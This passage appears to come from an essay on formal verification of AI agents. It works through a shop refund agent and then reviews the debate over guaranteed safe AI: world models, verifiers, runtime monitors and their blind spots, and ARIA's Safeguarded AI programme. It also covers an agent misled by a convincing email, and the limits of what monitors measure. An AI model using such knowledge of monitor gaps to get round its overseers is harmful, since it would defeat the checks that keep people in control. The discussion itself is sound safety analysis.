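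If an agent needs a second verdict before it can act on a checker's verdict, it needs a third before it can act on the second, and so on. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent checker can't accept "if the checker accepts p, then p is true" for every p, but the regress would arise even if it could. The agent can delegate any single step from verdict to action, for example to a gate that pays whenever the solver accepts, but then the gate has to act on the solver's verdict. Some part of the system must act on a verdict without first getting another.

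According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a response to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although it is now a classic. The usual answer, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* gives, is that a logical system needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The rule the Tortoise lacks is *modus ponens*, which goes from "X" and "if X, then Y" to Y. Writing the rule down as one more statement doesn't help, because somebody still has to apply it. The philosopher Peter Winch wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something", in a passage quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*. The same page mentions a 1999 article in which Isashiki Takahiro concludes that all previous solutions fail and then attempts another.

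Engineers can build in a rule of acceptance, as they did for the verifier that acts on valid proofs. The gate then pays on "accept" without needing a further premise, which stops the regress. But a gate mistakenly set to pay on "reject" would stop it too, so stopping the regress doesn't show that the rule is good. The engineers need reasons for choosing the rule, such as the kernel's small size and the results of independent checkers. If Burge is right, the agent can reasonably follow the rule without knowing those reasons, but the engineers should be able to give them.

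### Choosing the question

Suppose a customer asks the shop to send a refund to a different card from the one used for the purchase. The agent has the solver check the date, the price and the manager's approval, but never checks who owns the new card. The solver accepts the request, and the shop sends the refund to a thief's card.

The agent could decide what to check by comparing costs. If asking a person costs $3 and always reveals a wrong card, it is worth asking about a $620 refund whenever the chance of a wrong card is above about 0.5%. An agent that puts the chance at 2% expects to lose $12.40 by not asking, so it asks. But a convincing email that misleads the agent about the card can also mislead it about whether the card needs checking. If the email leads the agent to put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is only 62 cents, and the agent doesn't ask.

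A separate program could choose which steps to check, which would help if it hadn't read the email, but somebody would still have to decide what that program looks for. The agent can't avoid the choice by checking everything, because every check adds new claims that might need checking, such as the claim that the formal statement is faithful. For payments, the shop can remove the choice from the agent by sending every payment through a gate that runs a fixed list of checks. The shop's engineers then choose the checks once, without a customer waiting, though they too may forget about cards.

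A checker can also give a correct verdict on a question that doesn't matter. A customer writes that her lamp flickers and that she needs a working one for a dinner on Saturday. The agent proves that the shop allows a refund and sends her $620. The rule was a faithful translation of the policy, the facts were right and the proof was valid, but she still doesn't have a working lamp for the dinner.

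The agent could formalise the customer's goal as "she has a working lamp by Saturday". A solver could then show that a replacement arriving on Friday achieves this goal and that a refund alone doesn't. On a long task, such a check may well stop the agent from drifting away from its goal. But somebody has to judge whether this goal is what the customer wants, since she might prefer to buy a lamp elsewhere. The agent can ask her, but her reply determines the specification, so she has no existing one to check the agent's answer against.

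### Premises about the world

A customer returns a box that should contain a lamp, and the order system records "item returned". The agent can prove from this record that a refund is due, but the lamp might not be in the box.

The shop can weigh the box and compare the result with its weight when shipped. The agent then relies on the scale, and on the customer not having replaced the contents with something of the same weight. If a warehouse worker opens the box, the agent relies on the worker's report. Each check replaces one premise about the world with others that are probably safer, but the agent always needs some such premise because logic and arithmetic alone can't show what is in a box.

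For one lamp, opening the box is enough. Researchers who want to prove that powerful AI systems won't cause serious harm disagree about a much larger version of the same problem.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In the boldest proposal, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry proofs of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones to require proofs before they act. They write that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Humans would keep control of the specification, and AI would help make sure it is complete.

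*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts, which are a *world model* that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It may prove that a harmful event can't happen in the model, or give an upper limit on the event's probability. World models range from trained black-box simulators, which offer little safety, to models formally verified against the laws of physics.

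Even with a perfect specification, a guarantee about the real world needs several premises:

- A valid proof holds however clever or dishonest the system that wrote it.
- The world model allows for everything relevant that could happen.
- The measurements that go into the model are accurate enough.
- The machine in use is the one that the proof describes.
- People can build the models and proofs before they need them.

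The critics accept the premise about proofs but object mainly to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the rover's onboard software, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

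Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating all of the body's about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

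*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A model is a *sound overapproximation* if it allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. The paper's suggested way to show that a virus can't infect people is to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. This method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

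This answers the demand for a simulation of the whole body, but the claim that a virus is harmless if no pair of proteins lets it in is a premise about biology. It also covers only one danger, since DNA can also do harm, as Dickson points out, if someone inserts it directly into a cell's own DNA. One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. That looks much easier to prove, because it concerns only the machine's output, but somebody still has to use knowledge of biology to compile the list of pathogens.

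Modeling human behavior is another difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can let a person do anything within a wide range, and that the verifier should check every possibility. This works for the rule that the shop's agent never pays more than $500 without approval, because the agent can be held to that limit whatever the customer writes. It works badly for the rule that the agent never misleads a customer, because that depends on what the customer comes to believe. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone would build a model of human psychology that is sure to include every possible reaction. The post concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

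Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose that at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. If a proof covers n steps, the specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is one in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A system that takes one step a minute would need an ε of about one in 52 million to have a 99% chance of running for a year without failure. ε can't be derived from the proof and has to come from tests or expert judgment.

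This formula is also relevant to whether advocates promise too much. Dickson writes that they expect to guarantee a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper asks only for a measurable limit on risk. He is right about that paper. But Tegmark and Omohundro write about making harmful actions provably impossible, so Dickson's criticism fits them better.

Even a good model needs accurate inputs. Dickson mentions a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The reply to the critics is again that a model can leave some values open. If a thermometer may be wrong by up to two degrees and the limit is 50, the controller can treat any reading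 above 48 as too hot. This is sound as long as the thermometer really is that accurate, which people find out by testing thermometers.

Advocates would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests the model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disagrees, saying that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. However, a monitor can detect only what it measures, and the switch to a backup has to happen while the situation is still recoverable. A drone may have time to slow down and land, but a payment may have already gone through by the time the monitor detects a problem.

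Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. The reply is that cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular system, but that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A signature can show that a chip holds a certain secret key, but not that the factory built the chip as designed.

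Dalrymple and colleagues make two general arguments against the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. But an attacker's model has to predict only one plan that works, whereas a model used for a guarantee has to cover every plan. The second, better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where people can examine them. This is a good reason to build such models, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

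### What researchers have built since

The largest test of these ideas in the sources on this dispute is a programme, initially led by Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in safety-critical areas. ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the machine learning part and wanted teams to try a "gatekeeper AI" on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

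ARIA has since moved away from the machine learning part, expanded its work on mathematical tools, and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. It says it made the change in response to the rapid progress of frontier AI.

Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that Clark Barrett, who worked on the 2024 paper, has co-founded a start-up called &Truth to verify programs in Lean. Metz adds that someone must still write the specification first.

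Much of the research on world models is still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally. It cites work on learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error, but presents the complete system as a vision. Yu's survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the way an agent carries out its actions.

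So far, this fits Dickson's expectation that formal verification would be most useful for software in the near term. It doesn't refute the advocates, since the reply to the critics had argued that secure software would be a major achievement by itself. A proof with a margin for error can establish a good deal about what a physical machine will do when the equations describing it are well tested, as they are for the controller with the barrier function. There is no comparable model of how a chatbot's advice affects the person who reads it.

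### The refund, step by step

Verifying the $620 refund from 28 days ago requires much less than a model of the world, but it still requires more than the solver's verdict. In the table, a step is "checked" if a program tests it for this refund, "trusted" if the shop relies on a record or system without testing it again, and "judged" if a person or model decides it without a formal test.

| What has to be right | Status | Who or what settles it |
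|---|---|---|
| The date, price and approval satisfy the formula | Checked | The solver |
| The order hasn't changed since the check | Checked | The payment system, by comparing version numbers |
| The order system has the right date and price | Trusted | The people and software that keep the records |
| The approval came from the manager | Trusted | The login system |
| The solver and the gate work correctly | Trusted | The engineers who tested them |
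| "Accept" is a good enough reason to pay | Trusted | The engineers who built in the rule |
| The formula matches the shop's policy | Judged | Someone who knows the policy, once |
| These are the right things to check | Judged | The engineers, when they design the gate |
| The customer wants a refund and not a new lamp | Judged | The agent, for every request |

The shop can replace some of these steps with others. It could check the purchase date against the bank's records, but it would then have to trust those records. It could also ask customers to choose "refund" or "replacement" on a form, so that the agent no longer has to guess from an email. Someone at the shop would then have to decide which choices to put on the form.
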